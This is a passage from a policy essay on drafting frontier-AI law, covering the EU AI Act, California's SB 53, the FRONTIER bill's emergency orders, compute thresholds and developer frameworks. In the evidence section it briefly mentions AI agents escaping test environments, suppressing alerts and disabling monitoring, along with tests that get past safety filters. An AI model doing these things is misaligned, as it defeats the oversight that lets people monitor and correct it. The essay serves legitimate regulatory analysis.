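The Act's text gives this argument considerable support. The duties fall on providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market. The definition of such a model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before that point. Under Recital 97, the duties also shouldn't apply to a provider's own model if the provider uses it only for internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others, and the use doesn't affect people's rights.

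The Commission could answer that Article 55 expressly covers systemic risks from the "development" of a model, which would make little sense if duties began only at release. The Commission's guidelines also treat a model's life as starting with the main pre-training run, and generally count later versions the same provider builds from that run as the same model. An experimental version of a model already on sale could therefore fall within the existing duties. The recital's exception might not apply if the internal model writes code for the provider's commercial products or breaks into a database of patients' records.

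The Commission's position is weaker when a company trains a model from scratch, uses it only for its own research and never releases it. The Commission's argument about development depends on a released model, so the provider's reading seems stronger in this case. Such a model could still attack European computers or speed up the company's work on its next model. The EU could close this gap by applying the duties once a provider starts using a model with high-impact capabilities internally, whether or not it plans a release. SB 53 and the FRONTIER bill already cover internal use to some extent.

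### When is a catastrophic risk imminent?

Under the FRONTIER bill, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use only over an "imminent catastrophic risk". The July text from the House of Representatives defines this as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of the harms described earlier. This differs from ordinary usage, in which a danger is imminent if the harm is about to happen, as when a chlorine tank has begun to split.

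"Imminent" therefore applies to the risk, not the harm. Suppose a model could foreseeably help someone build a weapon in five years. The harm is far away, but the risk already exists, so it is "present". On a literal reading, the secretary could suspend any model that poses a catastrophic risk, and "imminent" would add almost nothing.

A developer would argue that Congress can't have meant that. It could cite Bond v. United States (2014). Prosecutors in that case had charged a woman under a chemical weapons law for putting irritant chemicals on her rival's door handle. The statutory definition was broad enough to cover this, but the Supreme Court considered the ordinary meaning of "chemical weapon" and rejected the charge. The government could reply with hazardous waste cases, in which federal appeals courts have held that a danger can be "imminent" if the threat exists now, even if the harm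 would take years to appear. Either side could win, and that uncertainty is a poor basis for a power to halt a company's main product.

American mining law has a better definition, which ties imminence to the time available for prevention. It treats a danger as imminent if a condition could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious injury before anyone can fix it. Suppose a developer is about to publish the weights of a model that broke into half of the realistic hospital networks on which evaluators tested it. A judge who required imminent harm might refuse to act, because the first real attack might be months away. Under a test modelled on mining law, the risk would already be imminent, because the developer can't recall the weights once people have copied them.

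### The steps to an emergency order

The bill would normally require the secretary to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. The secretary could skip this step if the risk were too urgent, and could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination, without a technical assessment.

Suppose the secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing and does so on 5 March. The secretary then has 30 days, until 4 April, to hold the hearing and decide. If the secretary decides on 4 April, the order lapses on 11 April unless a final one has replaced it. Without a hearing request, the provisional order would lapse after 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it repeatedly, but must make a new finding for each renewal based on the facts at the time.

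At the hearing, the secretary would have the burden of proving that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill doesn't define this term. In federal procurement, where agencies can suspend a contractor on adequate evidence of wrongdoing, it means enough information to support a reasonable belief. If the same meaning applied, the secretary could suspend a model without showing that a catastrophe was more likely than not, which seems right when the harm could be mass casualties.

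The hearing's obvious weakness is that the secretary, or a hearing officer the secretary chooses, would judge the secretary's own order. Except for constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until a final order replaced it. If the secretary let a provisional order lapse after 45 days, the developer might never get a ruling on whether the order was lawful. A court could set aside a final order only if it was arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could lead to ten years in prison.

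But the bill requires the secretary to describe in an order the acts or circumstances that create the risk "with reasonable particularity", along with any corrective action that could remove it and the criteria for lifting the order. In practice, the secretary would have to at least outline a risk pathway and identify which step the developer could prevent.

The rule on technical assessments works less well. If the secretary has published methods for judging these risks, the secretary must apply them to the model before making a final finding. But the section on emergency orders doesn't require the secretary to publish any methods, so a secretary who published none would have less to do and less to defend in court. Requiring the secretary to publish methods within a year of enactment would fix this.

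Anthropic's draft bill of October 2026 is narrower. The government would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk along one of three pathways, and a judge would have to make the order. If "imminent" has its ordinary meaning, the government could have trouble with harms that develop slowly, such as those from the published weights in the example above.

In the United States, a mine inspector who finds an imminent danger can order people out immediately. An OSHA inspector who finds one in a factory can warn the workers, but if the employer refuses to act, the labor secretary has to ask a federal judge for an order. The judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours and without hearing the other side, so requiring a judge needn't cause a long delay. An order issued this way usually lasts up to 14 days.

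### Evidence before anyone is hurt

In the hospital example, an official would need evidence on several links in the pathway. Most of it can exist before an attack.

| Question | Evidence available in advance | Who is likely to have it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Can the model carry out the attack? | Success rates in realistic test networks, with safeguards off | The developer or outside evaluators |
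| Will people misuse it, or will it act on its own? | Intelligence on criminal groups; records of agents leaving test environments | Governments, for the criminals; the developer, for its agents |
| Would safeguards stop it? | Tests that get past the filters; logs of agents switching off monitoring | The developer or outside evaluators |
| Would waiting be too late? | A planned release of weights; a stolen copy; agents still active on outside computers | The developer or the victims |

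Some of this evidence already exists for current models. According to the Associated Press, Bonta cites in his lawsuit OpenAI's October report that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. That finding would help prove that safeguards might fail, but an official who relied on it alone would probably lose under a narrow law, because it would not prove that the agents were about to cause mass casualties.

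The developer has most of the evidence, yet the section on emergency orders gives the secretary no power to demand documents or test a model. The bill's duties on very large developers partly make up for this. The licensed organisations that assess these developers would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours of determining that a model's inadequate safeguards posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The under secretary could also require an extra assessment at any time. Neither provision applies to smaller frontier developers, so the secretary might have little more than incident reports and public information when deciding whether to stop one of their models.

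### Does narrow wording help the enforcer?

Narrow wording gives the enforcer a list of things to prove, and the benzene case suggests that an order based on specific findings is easier to defend in court. If the statute required only a "foreseeable and material" risk, government lawyers might advise waiting because they couldn't tell whether they had enough evidence. Narrow wording also limits abuse. A secretary with loosely defined power could suspend a company's model to help a competitor or to punish the company's executives for their politics, and a deferential court might not stop it.

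The case for loose wording is that the regulator must prove every element of the definition, often with evidence the developer controls, so each added element gives the developer another way to escape the duty. An accident outside the listed pathways might not qualify. Proof is even harder when the matter is urgent, because there may be no time to run a good trial or reconstruct what thousands of agents did.

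The FRONTIER bill makes it more dangerous to define the emergency power too narrowly, because the bill's emergency orders would be the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk. If Congress adopted a stricter definition and kept this clause, the federal government might be unable to restrict a dangerous model that just missed the definition. Developers have a legitimate interest in stopping officials from using other laws to avoid the bill's safeguards, but the clause should at least leave older emergency powers available when officials cannot issue an order under the bill.

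Narrow wording seems to help most when it covers facts an enforcer can observe, such as test results, access and failed safeguards. Requiring proof of when the harm will occur does more damage, because no evaluator can predict the date of an attack. A law could therefore require specific findings about the model and its safeguards, but on timing require only a finding that waiting would leave too little time to prevent the harm. It could also allow a two-week suspension on a reasonable belief, and require stronger evidence and a judge's approval for anything longer. A wrongly accused developer would lose two weeks, and the government could use that time to test the model.

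## How can the text stay accurate as models change?

A law can go out of date as the models it covers change. Winter and Bullock describe how this happens in *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI. They call a rule "misspecified" when its proxy, such as training compute, fails to serve the rule's purpose. The rule may then cover things lawmakers never meant to regulate, miss things they did mean to regulate, or both.

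### The supercomputer threshold

In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of supercomputers because other countries could use them to design missiles and nuclear weapons. It defined supercomputers by their speed, and in 1991 the threshold was 195 million theoretical operations per second. Foreign manufacturers were soon selling faster computers, so American companies lost sales without the restriction keeping the technology from anyone. The Clinton administration raised the threshold six times, and by the end of 2000 it was 85 billion operations per second, more than 400 times the 1991 level.

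These increases kept up with faster computers but not with clustering. In the late 1990s, buyers became able to link many cheap computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so they could exceed any limit by purchasing enough machines that were each below it. The government kept the old measure until 2006. By Winter and Bullock's count, the measure had no significant relation to its purpose for nearly seven years.

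Something similar could happen to compute thresholds for AI. An agency can adjust the figure as training gets cheaper, but no figure for training compute will cover a developer who gets the same capability by distilling a larger model or running a small one for longer. Whoever revises the law therefore needs the power to change what the threshold measures as well as the number.

Regulators also have to notice when a rule needs updating. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and Nvidia modified its chips to comply and kept selling there. The department closed that gap in October 2023 with a rule that took effect in less than a week, but by then the gap had been open for up to a year.

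Winter and Bullock recommend frequent reviews, fast updating and a statement of purpose in the text. The statement of purpose seems especially important for a compute threshold, because an official who has only the number can't tell whether to raise or lower it.

### Who may change the threshold?

| | Who may act | How fast | Criteria | Check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 51(3) | European Commission | No deadline to start; then three to six months for objections | Thresholds should reflect the state of the art | Parliament or Council can block the change |
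| California SB 53 | Department of Technology recommends; the legislature decides | Yearly reports, the first due by 1 January 2027; a new law normally takes effect the following January | Technological developments, scientific literature and accepted standards | Ordinary legislation, including the governor's veto |
| FRONTIER bill (pending) | An under secretary of commerce, who may only raise thresholds | Review at least every two years; at least 180 days before a change takes effect | Cover the developers that present catastrophic risk and no others | Public comment, then the courts |
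| EU Code of Practice | AI Office, working with providers and experts | The Act sets no interval; the chairs recommended about two years | New technology and emerging standards | Providers can decline to sign |

The European power is the broadest of the three that concern coverage. The Commission can raise or lower the threshold and supplement the benchmarks and indicators for high-impact capabilities. It could therefore add a capability test without waiting for a new law. The Commission makes these changes by delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months, which they can extend to six.

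The Commission appears not to have used this power by December 2026. Its online text of Article 51, which shows the Act as of 27 July 2026, still gives a threshold of 10^25 operations. Parliament and the Council did not change the figure when they amended the Act that month through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but in April Bertuzzi reported no commitment to one. Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall" act "when necessary", so it must update the threshold but has a lot of discretion over when.

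California's procedure is slower but leaves the decision with elected legislators. If the department recommends a new definition in January 2027 and the legislature passes it that September, it will normally apply from January 2028. SB 53 requires the department to prefer definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let developers know before training whether the law will cover them. Compute fits these criteria better than capability does, so the department may well recommend a different compute threshold.

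The FRONTIER bill lets an official raise thresholds but not lower them. This is a reasonable way to stop the official from extending the department's authority to many smaller companies without a vote in Congress, but Congress could also do that by writing a minimum into the statute, such as 10^25, and letting the official move the threshold anywhere above it. The 180-day delay is also poorly suited to a power that can only raise thresholds. Companies need notice of new duties, but raising a threshold only removes duties, so the delay mainly makes harmless developers wait for relief.

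Elsewhere the bill is more flexible. Under the House of Representatives text, the under secretary would have to review the minimum requirements for safety frameworks every year and could tighten or loosen them. The licensed organisations that assess very large developers would have to explain how their tests will keep up with the technology, and would lose their licences if new technology made their methods obsolete. This is a good way to remove an outdated test, since the regulator doesn't need a better one ready. *Escaping AI’s Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, similarly argues for oversight that can detect when its own measures are failing, instead of replacing each one only after developers have learned to beat it.

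In Europe, that kind of detection may depend on staffing. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter warned, in a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, that it was "nobody's job" at the AI Office to follow frontier developments and work out what they meant for its work. They wanted a dedicated foresight unit and 100 staff in the AI safety unit. The AI Act's panel of independent scientists, which can alert the Commission to risky models, held its first in-person meeting only in November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

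The AI Office gets some early warning from signatories of the Code, who must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their models have reached. If several companies expected to reach a new tier of biological capability within a year, the office would know which tests to update first.

None of the three powers over coverage extends to the harms or pathways. California's review covers the definitions of a frontier model and its developers, and the review in the FRONTIER bill covers compute, revenue and spending. Only new legislation can change the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, though a revised Code could list different risks. If models began to cause mass casualties by a route outside SB 53's three pathways, the department's annual report wouldn't have to mention it. Neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER bill adjusts the $1 billion damage figure for inflation,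 so smaller disasters will gradually meet it. At 3% inflation, $1 billion in ten years will be worth about $740 million in today's money.

### Statute, regulation or technical standard?

Legislators can reduce the need for amendments by putting the details that change fastest in documents that are easier to revise. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) divides the work among legislation, agency regulations, and voluntary standards from technical bodies. Legislation is the most abstract and the standards are the most specific.

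A requirement can be more specific if experts understand the risk and know what behaviour would reduce it, and if companies particularly need certainty. Companies' incentives matter too, because a company that profits from taking risks may exploit a loose requirement. Who should then supply the detail depends on who has the expertise, how often the requirement will need updating, whose interests fit the law's aim, and whether the body that delegates the task can supervise the result.

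Schuett and colleagues think the right level of detail depends on the duty. Rules on what developers must report can already be quite specific, because regulators know what information they want. Security rules fall somewhere in the middle, since national security agencies know a lot about protecting secrets but less about attacks specific to AI. Schuett and colleagues would keep capability thresholds and testing methods abstract for now, even in technical standards, because they think legislators, regulators and standards bodies all lacked the expertise to write them. They therefore think regulators should start by closely supervising the policies that companies write for themselves.

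Rules can become less specific as regulators learn, although some expect them to become more specific. American nuclear regulators began with detailed requirements and moved towards broader principles from the 1990s, because the detailed requirements had been burdensome and had not prevented major accidents such as Three Mile Island. The comparison with AI is imperfect because those regulators initially knew more than the industry did.

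The biological pathway is a good test of this division because the evidence on it has improved since 2024. Researchers have run a large laboratory trial with novices, and Righetti has published a definition of dangerous help that a trial could check. The split below uses the earlier sample clause.

| Level | Contents | Reason to change it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Statute | The harm; the pathway, in which a model helps people without specialist training make a pathogen; the rule that safeguards apply unless the developer rules this out | Models start to cause the harm by another route |
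| Regulation | How much extra success counts; who is a novice; the baseline; how long a result lasts | Better evidence on attackers, or a baseline that nobody can reproduce |
| Technical standard | The harmless reference task; the tools; recruitment, blinding and scoring | A new tool, or a task that has leaked to developers |

The sample clause keeps the ten-point threshold in the statute. Judged by the questions above, it may belong in a regulation instead, because experts disagree about the right level and may learn more. But setting the threshold is also a political choice about how much extra danger the public should accept. Legislators could write ten points into the statute as a starting value and let the agency raise or lower it, provided the agency publishes its reasons.

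Suppose that in 2028 commercial laboratories staffed by robots start accepting experiments directly from AI agents. A novice would no longer have to handle cell cultures, so regulators would learn much less about the risk from a trial that measures bench skills. If the statute required such a trial, only the legislature could fix it. Under this split, the standards body would add the robotic laboratory to the tools and write a new reference task. The statute would still apply because the model would still be helping someone without specialist training. However, if agents began ordering experiments on their own, there might be no novice to help. The pathway would then be wrong, and legislators would have to amend it.

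Technical standards may be the weakest level. The EU left much of the detail on high-risk AI systems to harmonised standards, which were late. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that this was partly why legislators postponed the duties on those systems to December 2027 and August 2028, delays of 16 and 12 months. Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* adds that regulators have trouble challenging companies' self-assessments because engineers and lawyers use such different vocabularies. Schuett and colleagues also warn that industry may dominate the bodies that write standards. For a danger as serious as a pandemic, the agency should probably write a basic test itself and let a standards body improve on it, so that the duty can apply even if the standard is late.

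### When developers rewrite their own thresholds

SB 53 avoids some of these delays by relying on developers' frameworks, which a company can update in days. But a company can weaken its commitments just as quickly. In 2024 Schuett and colleagues described four typical parts of a developer's policy on dangerous capabilities: thresholds, tests, matching safeguards, and a promise to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. In February 2026 Anthropic, one of the first companies to adopt such a policy, removed its promise to pause. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

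Competition explains Anthropic's change better than vague wording does. The condition it added is about competitors, and the old promise was fairly clear about what the company would do if its safeguards were inadequate. Vagueness may still have contributed, because a company that can't tell whether its model has crossed a threshold will find it harder to justify an expensive pause to its staff and investors, especially if its rivals carry on.

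The change may not have affected Anthropic's legal duties, because the company deals with statutory risks in separate documents. But SB 53 would allow a similar change to a framework that has legal force, as long as the developer published the new version and its reasons within 30 days. California would then enforce a weaker rule that no legislator or official had approved. Schuett and colleagues recommended relying on companies' policies at first, but they assumed that regulators would supervise the companies closely and could correct inadequate policies. SB 53 relies on companies' policies without giving regulators the power to correct them.

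Legislators could keep the flexibility and still limit this risk by letting developers strengthen their frameworks immediately but delaying any weaker threshold or safeguard for, say, 60 days, during which the regulator could object. A minimum set by regulation, like the one in the FRONTIER bill, would also stop a company from removing any commitment it included. Developers would complain, with some justification, that it isn't always obvious whether a new test is weaker. They could show that a new test is no weaker by running it and the old one on the same models.

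### Do vague laws have shorter lives?

A change of government is enough to explain why President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI didn't last. The order made developers report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold with little published reasoning behind it. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. The threshold had not yet become outdated, since no known model had crossed it. The 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal the order, saying it would hinder innovation, and a president can revoke an executive order with a signature, however well it is drafted.

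The 10^26 figure outlasted the order, as California, New York and Illinois used it in their laws and the FRONTIER bill's sponsors used it again. The same texts also share the figures of 50 people and $1 billion. Legislators copied the vague phrase "foreseeable and material" too, so exactness alone doesn't explain why the figures lasted. A simpler explanation is that companies wanted similar rules in every state and drafters found it easier to agree on wording that had already passed. Reuse is therefore poor evidence that 50 people is the right threshold, or that anyone has checked it since.

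Older technology laws don't suggest that vagueness shortens a law's life either. Winter and Bullock describe the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which regulated digital copying of music in great detail. Congress had expected people to use digital tape recorders, and its definitions excluded music stored on computer hard drives. A court held that an early MP3 player fell outside the act, which became obsolete in less than six years. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1984, by contrast, bans access to computers "without authorization", which, read literally, would criminalize people who share a password. It is still in force, largely because judges narrowed it, but prosecutors had already charged several people for breaking a website's terms or an employer's rules. Winter and Bullock chose these cases to illustrate drafting mistakes, so the cases can't show how often vague laws last. They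 do show that a law can remain in force long after it has stopped working, or before its meaning is settled.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026), an article in a Harvard law journal, warns that legislators who rush to govern a new technology may give up the advantages of general laws that apply to everyone over long periods. California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack gives this some support, because the state relied on broad laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance, while SB 53's definitions probably didn't make the attack reportable. Those broad laws can adapt to almost any technology, but they mostly apply after something has gone wrong, and a public nuisance statute doesn't specify which tests a developer should run before releasing a model.
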